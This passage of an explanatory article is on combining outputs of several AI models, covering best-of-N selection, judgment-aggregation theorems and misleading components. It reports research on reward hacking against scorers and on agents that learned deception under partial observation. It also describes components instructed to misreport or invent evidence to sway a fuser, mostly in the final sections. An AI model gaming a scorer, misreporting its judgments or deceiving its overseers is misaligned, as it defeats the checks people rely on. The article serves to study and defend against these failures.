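where *C* reflects how rarely the model produces good outputs and ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary outputs. The first term shrinks because a larger choice is more likely to include a good output. The second grows because a larger choice also brings in rare outputs, which hardly affect the scorer's average error. An output that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is easy to overlook in testing, but a selector that draws 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of meeting it. The second term describes a worst case, which Huang and colleagues show can really occur.

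The harm in practice depends heavily on the scorer. Huang and colleagues had the small model Phi-3-Mini answer benchmark questions and picked the highest-scored of 8,192 outputs. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single output.

| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
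| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Selecting outputs with the weakest scorer increased failures on GSM8K and probably on MMLU, where the increase was only slightly larger than the margin of error. The other scorers reduced failures on all three benchmarks, even with thousands of outputs to choose from.

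Researchers call this failure, in which scores rise without better results, *reward hacking*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem on its "inevitability". The theorem states only that true quality changes direction at most once as *N* grows, which allows steady improvement as well as a rise and fall. Gui and colleagues' analysis guarantees this limit only if the relationship between an output's score rank and its quality also changes direction at most once.

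### Softer selection, and a test with robots

A selector can rely less on the highest score if that score is often a fluke. *Soft* best-of-N picks an output at random, with probabilities given by the same softmax function that Sakana used for Fugu's training targets. A number λ (one divided by the temperature) sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If three outputs score 3, 2 and 1, the top one is picked 67% of the time with λ = 1 and 98% with λ = 4, while with λ = 0 all three are equally likely. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, soft selection with a well-chosen λ kept true quality near its peak as the number of outputs grew, while quality under ordinary selection declined. When the scorer was wrong from the start, the best λ was 0. To find λ with their method, an operator needs trustworthy quality scores for a sample of outputs.

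Softer selection helped less consistently in a study where the scores also covered safety. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot-control model on 60 simulated tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby human hand. Every few steps, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A scorer simulated each sequence and rated it, weighting safety and progress equally. The researchers then put errors into the scorer's simulation, either misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

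| | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulation | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulation | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Selecting with a faulty scorer was still slightly better than not selecting, but most of the safety benefit was lost. On some groups of tasks, results got worse as the number of proposals increased. When the simulated arm was too responsive, safe completion on one group of tasks involving human hands fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show that reversals can happen but don't indicate how often they do.

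They also counted *missed* unsafe choices, where the scorer predicted no violation but the movement caused one. On 40 of the tasks, increasing the number of proposals from five to 75 raised this count from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. With misplaced objects, a stricter rule that rejected every proposal with a predicted violation still made 95 unsafe choices from five proposals and 161 from 75. Part of this last increase may be because the rule chose nothing in 268 situations where none of the five proposals looked safe. The larger problem is that a filter can't remove dangers it doesn't predict, and searching more proposals for a high score finds more of them.

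Soft selection, with the best of four settings for each kind of error, raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. It also reduced violations. The gain in safe completion was only about one percentage point when objects were misplaced. No setting was best for both measures under every kind of error.

Another remedy, retraining the weights of the two scores, could backfire. When objects were misplaced, retraining set the safety score's weight to zero, presumably because its predictions had become nearly useless. Safe completion rose by about two points, but violations also rose, by 0.7 points. When the arm was too weak, retraining made both measures worse. An overseer who knew only that the selector had a safety score could easily miss that it had learned to ignore that score.

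### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Scorers are often least reliable on outputs unlike those they learned from. A *pessimistic* selector therefore marks down outputs whose scores may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues' version limits how far selection can move the mix of outputs away from what the model normally produces. They prove that its guarantee does not get worse as *N* grows. With the OASST scorer, it turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain, about the size of the margin of error. With the best scorer on that benchmark, it gained slightly less than ordinary selection.

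Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply the penalty to each output separately:

1. Generate ordinary answers to training questions and record the scorer's internal activity as it reads them.
2. Train a small network to predict that activity.
3. For a new output, measure how wrong the network's prediction is. A large error suggests that the output is unfamiliar.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the score, and pick the output with the highest result.

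The network was trained on GSM8K and tested on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows accuracy when selecting among a small Llama model's outputs with the OASST scorer.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, best number of outputs | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Score alone, 512 outputs | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty, 512 outputs | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
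| Penalty alone, 512 outputs | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helped, but on the two harder benchmarks the selector did best when it picked the most familiar output regardless of score. On BIG-Bench Hard, using the score did so much harm that subtracting the penalty only partly offset it.

Some of the method's success may also come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the scorer ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it lacked the required final line. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th. A short, correct and properly formatted answer to another question rose from 976th to first.

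Familiar answers can also be wrong. If the pharmacy's models usually approve ibuprofen with lisinopril, the penalty would apply to the rare answer with a kidney warning and make the shared error more likely to be selected.

### Scorers with favourites

Many products choose among only three or four outputs, so extreme errors are rare. But a scorer can still do damage if it has a consistent preference, such as for long answers, a confident tone, or outputs from the model doing the judging.

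Suppose component B's outputs are better than component A's by 1 on average. The quality of each component's outputs has a variance of 1, as does the scoring error. The selector receives one output from each component, and the scorer adds a fixed bonus to the score of A's output.

| Bonus for A | Selector picks A | Expected quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
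| 2 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.40 |

Always using B gives an expected quality of 1, and a random pick gives 0.5. A fair selector is slightly better than the best single component. A bonus of 1 is enough to make the selector worse than B alone, and a bonus of 3 makes it worse than a random pick. This bias does the most harm when it favours the weaker component.

A model that judges its own outputs may well score them too highly. Goel and colleagues found that graders favoured models similar to themselves, and a judge is most similar to itself. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from outside the pool, though perhaps not by much, because models from different companies also share many errors.

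A preference for length works slightly differently, because the bonus varies from one output to the next. If length is unrelated to quality, the preference acts as additional scoring error. In the normal model, a preference with a variance of 1 would reduce the expected quality of the highest-scored of 100 outputs from 1.77 to 1.45. If longer outputs are also worse, drawing more outputs gives the selector more bad ones to prefer. All of this can happen even if no component tailors its outputs to the scorer, and one that did could do more harm.

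### Combining several scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors they don't share. In the normal model, the winner's expected quality is the perfect scorer's result divided by √(1 + *v*), where *v* is the error variance of the averaged score. For *k* scorers that each have an error variance of 1 and errors correlated at ρ, *v* = (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*, as with the votes of Kohli's judges. The table applies this to the best of 100 outputs, using those judges' MNLI correlation of 0.39 for the correlated scorers.

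| Scorers | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 2.04 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.13 |

When scorers' errors are correlated, even an unlimited number of scorers would recover only about half of the quality lost to scoring errors. Kohli measured correlations between right and wrong verdicts, not between scores, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

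A more cautious rule ranks outputs by the lowest score that any scorer gives them. This works especially well against glitches. In the first glitch example, adding a second scorer with independent glitches would raise the accuracy of the best of 100 from 68% to more than 99%, because both scorers would overrate the same output only once in 10,000 times. If the glitches always affected the same outputs, the second scorer would make no difference. Similarly, taking the lowest score doesn't remove a bias toward long answers that all the scorers share.

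Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which combining scorers reduced reward hacking, but the benefits were limited. One of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues, reports in its title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Adding a scorer trained on different evidence, such as pharmacists' corrections, may therefore help more than adding another general-purpose judge.

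### Checking the highest scores

An operator can test directly whether selection is doing harm. Gui and colleagues start from an exact formula for how often the winner is right. Let *Q*(*u*) be the success rate of outputs at position *u* in the score ranking, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. With *N* outputs:

success rate of the winner = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

This is a weighted average of the success rates at all positions. With one output, the weights are equal, and with 64, almost half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. Selection reduces failures when the weighted average is above the unweighted average and amplifies them when it is below. The same scorer can therefore reduce failures when choosing among four outputs but amplify them when choosing among 64.

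To run the check, testers need several outputs per question and a reliable way to tell which are right. They compare the success rate among the highest-scored outputs with the success rate overall. If the top group does worse, they use half the questions to find the best limit on *N* and the other half to confirm that the limit helps.

Gui and colleagues tested picking the highest-scored output on 65 combinations of a scorer and a benchmark, with 32 outputs per question. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scored eighth of outputs was right less often than the average output. For three of the scorers, any selection did harm. Compared with a random pick, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs reduced accuracy by 17.1 percentage points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. These are clear cases of a selector amplifying errors, and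 the Nemotron result shows that even a scorer with 340 billion parameters can do so.

In the six bad combinations, limiting *N* improved accuracy by 9.2 points on average, and soft selection did equally well. Over all 65 combinations, the gains were less than one point, because most scorers had no problem to fix. A simpler measure, how often the scorer ranks a right output above a wrong one, predicted where a limit would help about as well as the check did. The check's advantage is that it shows at which values of *N* the trouble starts.

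Small changes to the scorer's input can also shift that point. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu scorer mathematics questions together with their answers, they found no clear decline with up to 256 outputs. When they gave it only the answers, accuracy peaked at four outputs and was 6 points lower at 256. They found no clear decline when they hid the question but kept the normal chat format, so the change of format may have caused the drop. An operator should therefore run the check on the exact set-up in use, and not rely on the result for more outputs than the check included.

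The pharmacy would also need to check each kind of question separately, because a scorer that works well on most questions may fail on one kind, as several did on code. A pharmacist could read the top-scored answers about drug interactions along with a random sample of the rest. If the kidney warning is missing more often from the top-scored answers, the selector is making the assistant more dangerous on those questions, even if its average score is high.

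## Can consistent component judgments always be combined into a consistent verdict?

An answer often contains several connected claims, such as a recommendation and the reasons for it. If an arbiter combines the components' answers claim by claim, the result can contradict itself even if each component's answer is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Philosophers and economists later proved that it also affects methods other than majority voting, and that every way of avoiding it requires giving up some other desirable property.

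### Three components and a contradiction

Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant stop repeat prescriptions. The assistant receives a message, apparently from a doctor, with a request to stop a customer's lisinopril. It should act if and only if the message is reliable evidence and company rules permit the action without a pharmacist's approval. All three models accept this policy but judge the case differently.

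| | The evidence is reliable | The action is permitted | Therefore act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose an action should be taken only if the evidence is reliable and the action is permitted, and that it should be taken whenever both conditions hold. Models A and B classify the evidence as reliable, and models A and C classify the action as permitted. Only A accepts both conditions, so only A supports taking the action. Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the action that follows from them.

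This is known as the *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take their first example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. If the judges vote as the three models did, the court will find the defendant liable if it votes on each condition separately, but not if it votes directly on liability.

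### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the contradiction. They set three conditions for a rule that turns the members' judgments into a group judgment:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgments the members might hold, provided each member is consistent and has a view on every claim.
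- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and the same standard applies to every claim.

They also require the group's judgments to be rational in three ways. The group must accept every claim or its negation (*completeness*), never accept both (*consistency*), and accept whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts (*deductive closure*). They prove that no rule can meet all their requirements for a group of two or more if the claims include two logically independent ones, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

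The table above contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the verdict on a claim depends only on how many models accept it, so claims with equal support must get the same verdict. Exactly two models accept each of the claims "the evidence is reliable", "the action is permitted" and "don't act", so the rule must accept all three or none.

1. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the first two claims together imply that the assistant should act.
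2. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "act", the negation of "don't act". But "act" implies that the evidence is reliable and the action permitted, and the rule has accepted neither.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of members. Adding one member who accepts both conditions and another who rejects both gives each of the three claims one more supporter, so their support stays equal. In an even group, members can split equally between "act" and "don't act", and the rule must then accept both or neither. None of this depends on the threshold for acceptance, so the theorem also covers rules such as two-thirds majority.

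Giving components different weights breaks anonymity, but that alone doesn't help much. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, dropped the anonymity condition and found that, for many sets of connected claims including this one, the only remaining rules always copy one particular member's judgments or always reverse them. If the pharmacy's models have weights of 40, 35 and 25, any two still outvote the third, so the contradiction remains. Weights of 60, 25 and 15 remove it, but only because the first model outweighs the other two combined, so its judgments always become the verdict.

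They also weakened systematicity to *independence*, which lets each claim have its own standard but still considers only the judgments on that claim, and added the condition that a claim everyone accepts must pass. For more tightly connected sets of claims, the only rule that meets these conditions is to always copy the same member. Ranking three or more options involves such a set, and for rankings without ties the result is Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result in voting theory. A selector that ranks answers by majority votes on pairs could run into this problem. If three judges rank the answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so no answer beats both of the others.

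The claims about the prescription are less tightly connected, and independence still allows a consistent rule for them. The assistant could accept each of the three claims if all the models accept it and reject it otherwise. This never produces a contradiction, because all the models accept "act" exactly when they all accept both conditions. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, call this kind of rule an oligarchy, in which a set of members decides whatever they agree on and a default applies when they disagree. The assistant would be very cautious, since any model could block any action. It would also report that the evidence is unreliable and the action forbidden, although only one model in three believes either.

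The same problem arises with numbers. Suppose one model recommends 200 mg of a painkiller six times a day and another recommends 400 mg three times a day, for a daily total of 1,200 mg either way. Averaging each number separately gives 300 mg, 4.5 times a day, and a total of 1,200 mg, but 300 × 4.5 is 1,350. Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that medians can fail in the same way. They prove an impossibility theorem for any problem in which three or more quantities are irreducibly connected, meaning that any two judgments can be consistent with each other while a third contradicts them. For such problems, no rule can always give consistent results while combining the judgments on each quantity separately and meeting four other conditions, such as treating all members equally.

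### What each kind of arbiter gives up

Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one case of the problem, but they don't analyse routers, selectors or fusers, so the conclusions below about those arbiters are inferences from the theorems.

A router violates anonymity because the component it picks decides the whole case. If it picks model B, the assistant refuses because B classifies the action as not permitted, even though A and C would have classified it as permitted. The answer is as consistent as model B's judgments, which may not be fully consistent.

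A selector also forwards one component's whole answer. If its score depends only on the text and not on which model wrote it, it satisfies anonymity but not systematicity, because whether a claim reaches the user depends on the rest of the answer containing it. For example, "the evidence is reliable", "the action is permitted" and "don't act" each had two supporters, but if the selector picks B's answer, only two of those claims reach the user.

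Forwarding whole answers preserves consistency only within each answer. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes limit what it can then decide consistently. A conversation has the same problem if a router sends one question to A, the next to C and the last to B. The assistant could tell a pharmacist that the message is reliable, then that the action is permitted, and finally that it won't act. Keeping a conversation on one model, as Microsoft's router sometimes does to save money, would make this less likely.

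A fuser can produce the contradiction in a single answer. If it kept every claim that most components support, it would write that the message is reliable, that the rules permit stopping the prescription, and that it has therefore left the prescription in place. A capable language model would probably detect such an obvious contradiction, but it might miss one in a long report whose reasons and recommendation are pages apart. To repair the answer, the fuser has to overrule a majority on at least one claim or leave something undecided.

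Researchers have studied several rules for doing this. The table shows what each does with the three models' judgments.

| Rule | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions and deduce the action (*premise-based*) | Act | Systematicity |
| Vote only on the action (*conclusion-based*) | Don't act | Judgments on the conditions |
| Choose the consistent set nearest to the members' judgments (*distance-based*) | Three-way tie | Systematicity |
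| Follow one chosen model | Depends on the model | Anonymity |
| Accept only claims with more than two-thirds support | No decision | Completeness |

Premise-based voting can lead to an action that every member opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, which they should do only if three conditions hold. Each employee accepts two of the conditions, and each rejects a different one. Every condition therefore gets a majority, although all three employees would vote against giving up the pay rise.

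Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that the result can also depend on how finely someone divides the conditions. Suppose a customer needs a warning if she has kidney disease or is dehydrated. One model thinks she has kidney disease, another thinks she is dehydrated, and the third thinks neither. If the models vote on each condition separately, both are rejected and she gets no warning. If they vote on whether she has either condition, she gets the warning by two votes to one. An operator could therefore omit necessary warnings by writing a more detailed checklist.

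**Distance-based rules** choose the consistent set of judgments that requires changing the fewest of the models' judgments. In the prescription example, adopting any one model's answer means changing two judgments for each of the other two models, or four in total. Rejecting both conditions and the action means changing five, so the rule excludes that option but leaves the models' own answers tied. Suppose instead that seven models accept each condition by five votes to two and oppose acting by four to three, with three models accepting both conditions. The rule then accepts both conditions and recommends acting, which overrules the majority in the closest of the three votes. This is a reasonable repair, but it violates independence as well as systematicity, because the verdict on each claim can depend on the votes on the others.

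A **high enough threshold** prevents contradictions. For *k* connected claims, List and Pettit require more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members to support a claim before the group accepts it. Each accepted claim is then rejected by fewer than 1/*k* of the members, so at least one member must accept all of the accepted claims. Since that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too. With nine components, each claim would need seven votes if there were three connected claims, and all nine if there were ten. An assistant that refers undecided cases to a pharmacist could work this way, though List and Pettit warn that a group that needs near-agreement can end up in "suspended animation".

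Another way to get a consistent verdict is to give up universal domain and rely on the members' views following an order. Suppose A accepts both conditions, B accepts only that the evidence is reliable, and C accepts neither. The models can then be ordered from most to least willing to act, and the majority always agrees with the middle model, whose judgments are consistent. Discussion between the models might produce such an order, but it might not make them much more accurate, as with Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams of copies.

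### Should the components vote on the reasons or the action?

A rule that gives consistent verdicts can still give wrong ones. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the accuracy of premise-based and conclusion-based voting under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time about each of two conditions, and all their errors are independent.

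If both conditions are true, a majority is right about each one with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. Premise-based voting accepts the action only if the majority is right about both, which happens with probability 0.784², or 61%. In conclusion-based voting, each judge accepts the action if they accept both conditions, which happens with probability 0.7² = 0.49. A majority of the three judges accepts the action 49% of the time.

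If both conditions are false, premise-based voting gives the wrong verdict only if majorities are wrong about both, which happens 0.216², or 5%, of the time. A single judge wrongly accepts both conditions 9% of the time, and a majority of judges does so 2% of the time. The table also includes the case where exactly one condition is true.

| Conditions | Premise-based voting right | Conclusion-based voting right | Majority contradicts itself |
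|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 61% | 49% | 13% |
| One true | 83% | 89% | 6% |
| Both false | 95% | 98% | 2% |

The two procedures give different results only when the majority contradicts itself, so the last column is also the gap between them, apart from rounding. In those cases premise-based voting always results in "act" and conclusion-based voting in "don't act". The choice between them therefore depends partly on how often acting is right. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the other, both procedures are right about 81% of the time. If each is true 70% of the time, premise-based voting is right more often (74% versus 70%). If each is true 30% of the time, conclusion-based voting is right more often (89% versus 87%).

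How harmful each kind of mistake is also matters. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave that question open, but it may be decisive for the pharmacy. When only one condition is true, premise-based voting would wrongly stop the prescription 17% of the time and conclusion-based voting 11%. The pharmacy might accept more missed requests to get fewer dangerous actions, especially if a person reviews the refusals.

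Premise-based voting is always at least as good as conclusion-based voting at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. In this example, it gets both conditions right 61% of the time, whether they are true or false, while in conclusion-based voting a majority of judges gets both right 49% of the time. Some of the correct refusals in conclusion-based voting come from judges who are wrong about which condition fails. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised the model and also favour premise-based voting for getting both the decision and the reasons right.

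Adding judges can make conclusion-based voting less accurate. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time about each condition and both conditions are true. Going from three independent judges to nine raises the accuracy of premise-based voting from 42% to 54%, but lowers the accuracy of conclusion-based voting from 30% to 19%. Each judge accepts both conditions only 36% of the time, so the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

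An arbiter that sees the individual votes can also use the size of each majority, as in a variant of premise-based voting considered in *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*. Suppose a condition has a 50% prior chance of being true and judges who are each 70% accurate accept it by two votes to one. The chance that it is true is then 70%. If two conditions are accepted this way, the chance that both are true is only 49%, so refusing is slightly more likely to be right than acting. If each condition had a 70% prior chance of being true, the same votes would raise the chance that both are true to 71%, and acting would be better. A stacked model could learn this from past votes and outcomes, including how much weight to give each component. But if it learned only to predict whether acting was right, it would output a decision without a judgment on either condition.

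### Would components really disagree like this?

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how likely the contradiction is. A consistent judge can accept both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither. Three judges have 4³ = 64 possible combinations of views, and six of these produce the contradiction. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a contradiction is 9.4%, and it rises towards 25% as the number of judges increases.

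A group of similar components would contradict itself less often. Suppose the three 70%-accurate judges give identical judgments in half of the cases and independent ones in the rest. When both conditions are true, the contradiction then occurs 6.5% of the time instead of 13%. Kohli cites research showing that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, even across model families. List also notes that contradictions become rarer if a judge who is right about one condition tends to be right about the other. They never occur if each judge is always either right about both or wrong about both.

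However, components have more chances to disagree in this way when an answer has more conditions. Suppose three components each judge any given condition correctly 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and all the conditions are true. The majority would accept every condition but reject the conclusion in 1.2% of cases with two conditions, 9% with five and 28% with ten. With ten conditions, each component makes at least one mistake 40% of the time, usually about a condition that the other two get right.

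List gives some evidence that votes on connected questions can produce a combination that few people support. In a 1990 referendum in California, less than 6% of sampled voters supported the winning combination of results on three related environmental proposals. The three results didn't contradict each other, but they would have contradicted the result of a separate vote on the whole package, which presumably would have failed.

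None of these figures measures how often language models produce the pattern, so the objection may be right for short answers from similar models, but it is much weaker for long chains of reasons. An operator can measure how often the pattern occurs by asking each component for its verdict on every condition as well as on the action, and counting the cases in which the majorities conflict. Testing each claim for accuracy wouldn't reveal these conflicts. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), a paper on panels of evaluators, notes that research on group decisions treats accuracy, dependence between members and logical coherence as separate criteria.

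### Asking a combined system for its reasons

Suppose the assistant uses conclusion-based voting and leaves the prescription in place, and a pharmacist asks why. No reason for refusing has majority support. B refused because it thought the action wasn't permitted, and C because it thought the evidence was unreliable. If the assistant gives either reason, it presents a minority view as its own. If it reports the majority's view on each condition, it gives two reasons for acting and none for refusing.

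Premise-based voting makes the question easier to answer, because the votes on the conditions determine the action. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that this lets people challenge a decision by challenging its reasons. The pharmacist could check the message and reverse the decision if it turned out to be fake. The pharmacist can rely on this only if the assistant reports the votes it actually used. A language model asked afterwards to explain the decision could write a plausible argument that had no effect on it.

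A router or selector can pass on the chosen component's stated reasons along with its answer. Those reasons may be coherent, but they don't explain why the arbiter chose that component or reveal that the others would have disagreed. If a router sends the pharmacist's "why?" to a different model, that model may describe how it would have decided the case.

With conclusion-based voting, the table of votes may be the most useful explanation. It would show the pharmacist that two models refused for different reasons and that settling either question could change the result. C would have no reason left to refuse if she confirmed that the message was genuine, and neither would B if she confirmed that the rules permitted the action. Either way, two of the three models would then favour stopping the prescription, though one of them might still be wrong about the other condition.

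## How far can one misleading component sway the result?

The models in the prescription example all reported their own judgments. Suppose instead that training has rewarded model C whenever the assistant's final decision matched C's own. C judges that the action is permitted but the evidence is unreliable, so it would decide not to act. If all three models report honestly, premise-based voting leads the assistant to act. But if C reports that the action is not permitted, only A still says it is, and the assistant leaves the prescription in place.

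### When false reports pay

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, identified which rules allow this. They call a rule *manipulable* if a member who disagrees with the group's judgment on some claim could reverse that judgment by misreporting its own. A rule that works for any consistent and complete judgments avoids this if and only if it is both independent, as defined earlier, and *monotonic*, meaning that extra support for a claim never causes the group to reject it.

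To see why these two conditions are enough, suppose a member rejects a claim that the group accepts. Under an independent rule, misreporting its judgments on other claims doesn't affect this one. The only way to misreport its judgment on this claim is to support it, and under a monotonic rule, added support can't get the claim rejected.

Conclusion-based voting meets both requirements, but premise-based voting is not independent, because the votes on the conditions determine the action. If the members care only about the action, the two procedures still reach the same decision, because a member who opposes the action does best under premise-based voting by rejecting both conditions. Each condition then gets as many votes as the action would. Members who care only about the conditions have no reason to misreport under premise-based voting.

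A second theorem covers tightly connected claims. The claims about the prescription are tightly connected if the models can also disagree about the policy that links the conditions to the action. For such claims, a rule that cannot be manipulated, always gives a complete and consistent verdict, and could accept or reject any of the claims must always copy the same member. Dietrich and List compare this to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections with three or more options.

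A fuser that weighs claims together is not independent, because the reports on one claim can affect its verdict on another. So for some combination of judgments, a component could change a verdict to match its own judgment by misreporting, and training the fuser better can't rule this out. Whether a component does this depends on what its own training rewarded.

A non-manipulable rule can also be fragile. If a rule requires all the models to agree, no model can gain by misreporting as long as they all accept the policy, but one misleading model could still block every action. The definition of non-manipulability also covers only members that try to get the group to adopt their own judgments. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it. When a member's aims and judgments differ in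 this way, it has a reason to misreport even under a rule that always copies that member.

### Mistaken and misleading components

A *misleading* component gives wrong answers because its training or instructions favour them, whereas a *mistaken* one does so because of gaps in its knowledge or reasoning. A misleading component can therefore fail on exactly the requests where failure does most harm, argue against a right answer it could have given, and overstate its confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises defences that rely on agents' own reports of their reliability, because they assume that misleading agents report honestly.

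A component can learn to mislead without being told to. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), training agents for task success raised their deception rate to nearly 100% on all three tasks. The raters saw only part of what each agent did, so hidden actions that improved the result earned a reward. An arbiter that receives only finished outputs might reinforce the same behavior in components trained for its approval, though the study did not test this.

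Voting limits the damage one component can do. Suppose three components vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 78% of the time. Replacing one component with a coin toss lowers this to 70%, and replacing it with one that always votes for the wrong answer lowers it to 49%. With nine such components, replacing one with a component that is always wrong lowers the majority's accuracy from 90% to 81%.

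One misleading component can shift an average by any amount. If two models give a maximum daily dose of 1,200 mg and a misleading one gives 6,000 mg, the average is 2,800 mg. The median is still 1,200 mg, however extreme the third number is. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies robust statistics of this kind to panels of model judges and proves limits on the bias that faulty judges can introduce. It leaves correlation between judges to future work, which is a serious gap because Kohli's judges shared many errors.

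A fuser doesn't give each component a fixed share of the decision. It reads arguments, and one persuasive output may outweigh two honest ones.

### A misleading component in a team of six

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested how well a fuser resists a misleading component. They used an arrangement called Mixture of Agents, with six components in two layers and a final fuser:

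1. Three components answer the request separately.
2. Three more components each read all three answers and write a new one.
3. The fuser reads the three new answers and writes the final one.

Three open models from 2024 usually filled the six positions: WizardLM-2, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The fuser was also an ordinary language model following instructions, usually Llama 3.1 70B.

One task was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length. With honest components, including the larger Llama 3.1 405B in the second layer, the system scored 49.2%. The researchers then instructed the 405B model to argue that the earlier answers were wrong and allowed it to invent evidence. The score fell to 37.9%, about the same as the 38.1% the fuser's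 model scores on its own.

With Mixtral as the first misleading component, the score fell less, from 48.3% to 43.8%. It fell to 38.1% with two misleading components in the second layer and 24.7% with three. The fuser would have scored higher by ignoring all three and answering the request itself. The evidence is mixed on Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that stronger misleading components do more harm. Llama 405B lowered the score most, by 11.3 points, but the small Llama 8B lowered it by 7.0 points and the much larger Mixtral by only 4.5.

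The other task used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The components had the passage, but the fuser had to rely on their explanations. Wolf and colleagues told the honest components the right answer and asked them to guide the fuser towards it without stating it. They also created two kinds of bad component. A *promoter* got the same instructions as an honest component, but with a wrong answer marked as correct, so it was mistaken. An *opposer*'s prompt also marked the right answer as incorrect and asked for an argument against it, which could depart from the passage. An opposer therefore counts as misleading, although nobody told it which answer was really right.

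The table shows the system's accuracy with one bad component in the second layer. In the *split* conditions, each component saw only its own part of the passage. In the last two rows, the bad component also did not see the first layer's answers.

| | All honest | One mistaken | One misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B fuser, whole passage | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 70B fuser, split | 97.2% | 93.2% | 80.2% |
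| Llama 70B fuser, split, earlier answers hidden | 97.2% | 82.6% | 68.5% |
| Mixtral fuser, split, earlier answers hidden | 92.8% | 70.2% | 44.3% |

In the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found with a single misleading component, the Mixtral system's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. (Another of their tables gives 97.2% for the system with no misleading component, which would make the fall slightly larger.) Without help from the components, Mixtral got 37.9% of the questions right, so one misleading component removed most of the benefit of the other five.

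This worst case is also an amplified failure, because the Mixtral fuser did much worse than picking one of the three second-layer components at random. Two of the three had the right answer, so a random pick would be right about two-thirds of the time if the honest components always pointed to it. The Llama fuser did about as well as a random pick in the same conditions and clearly better in the others.

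### Why split information and smaller fusers made it worse

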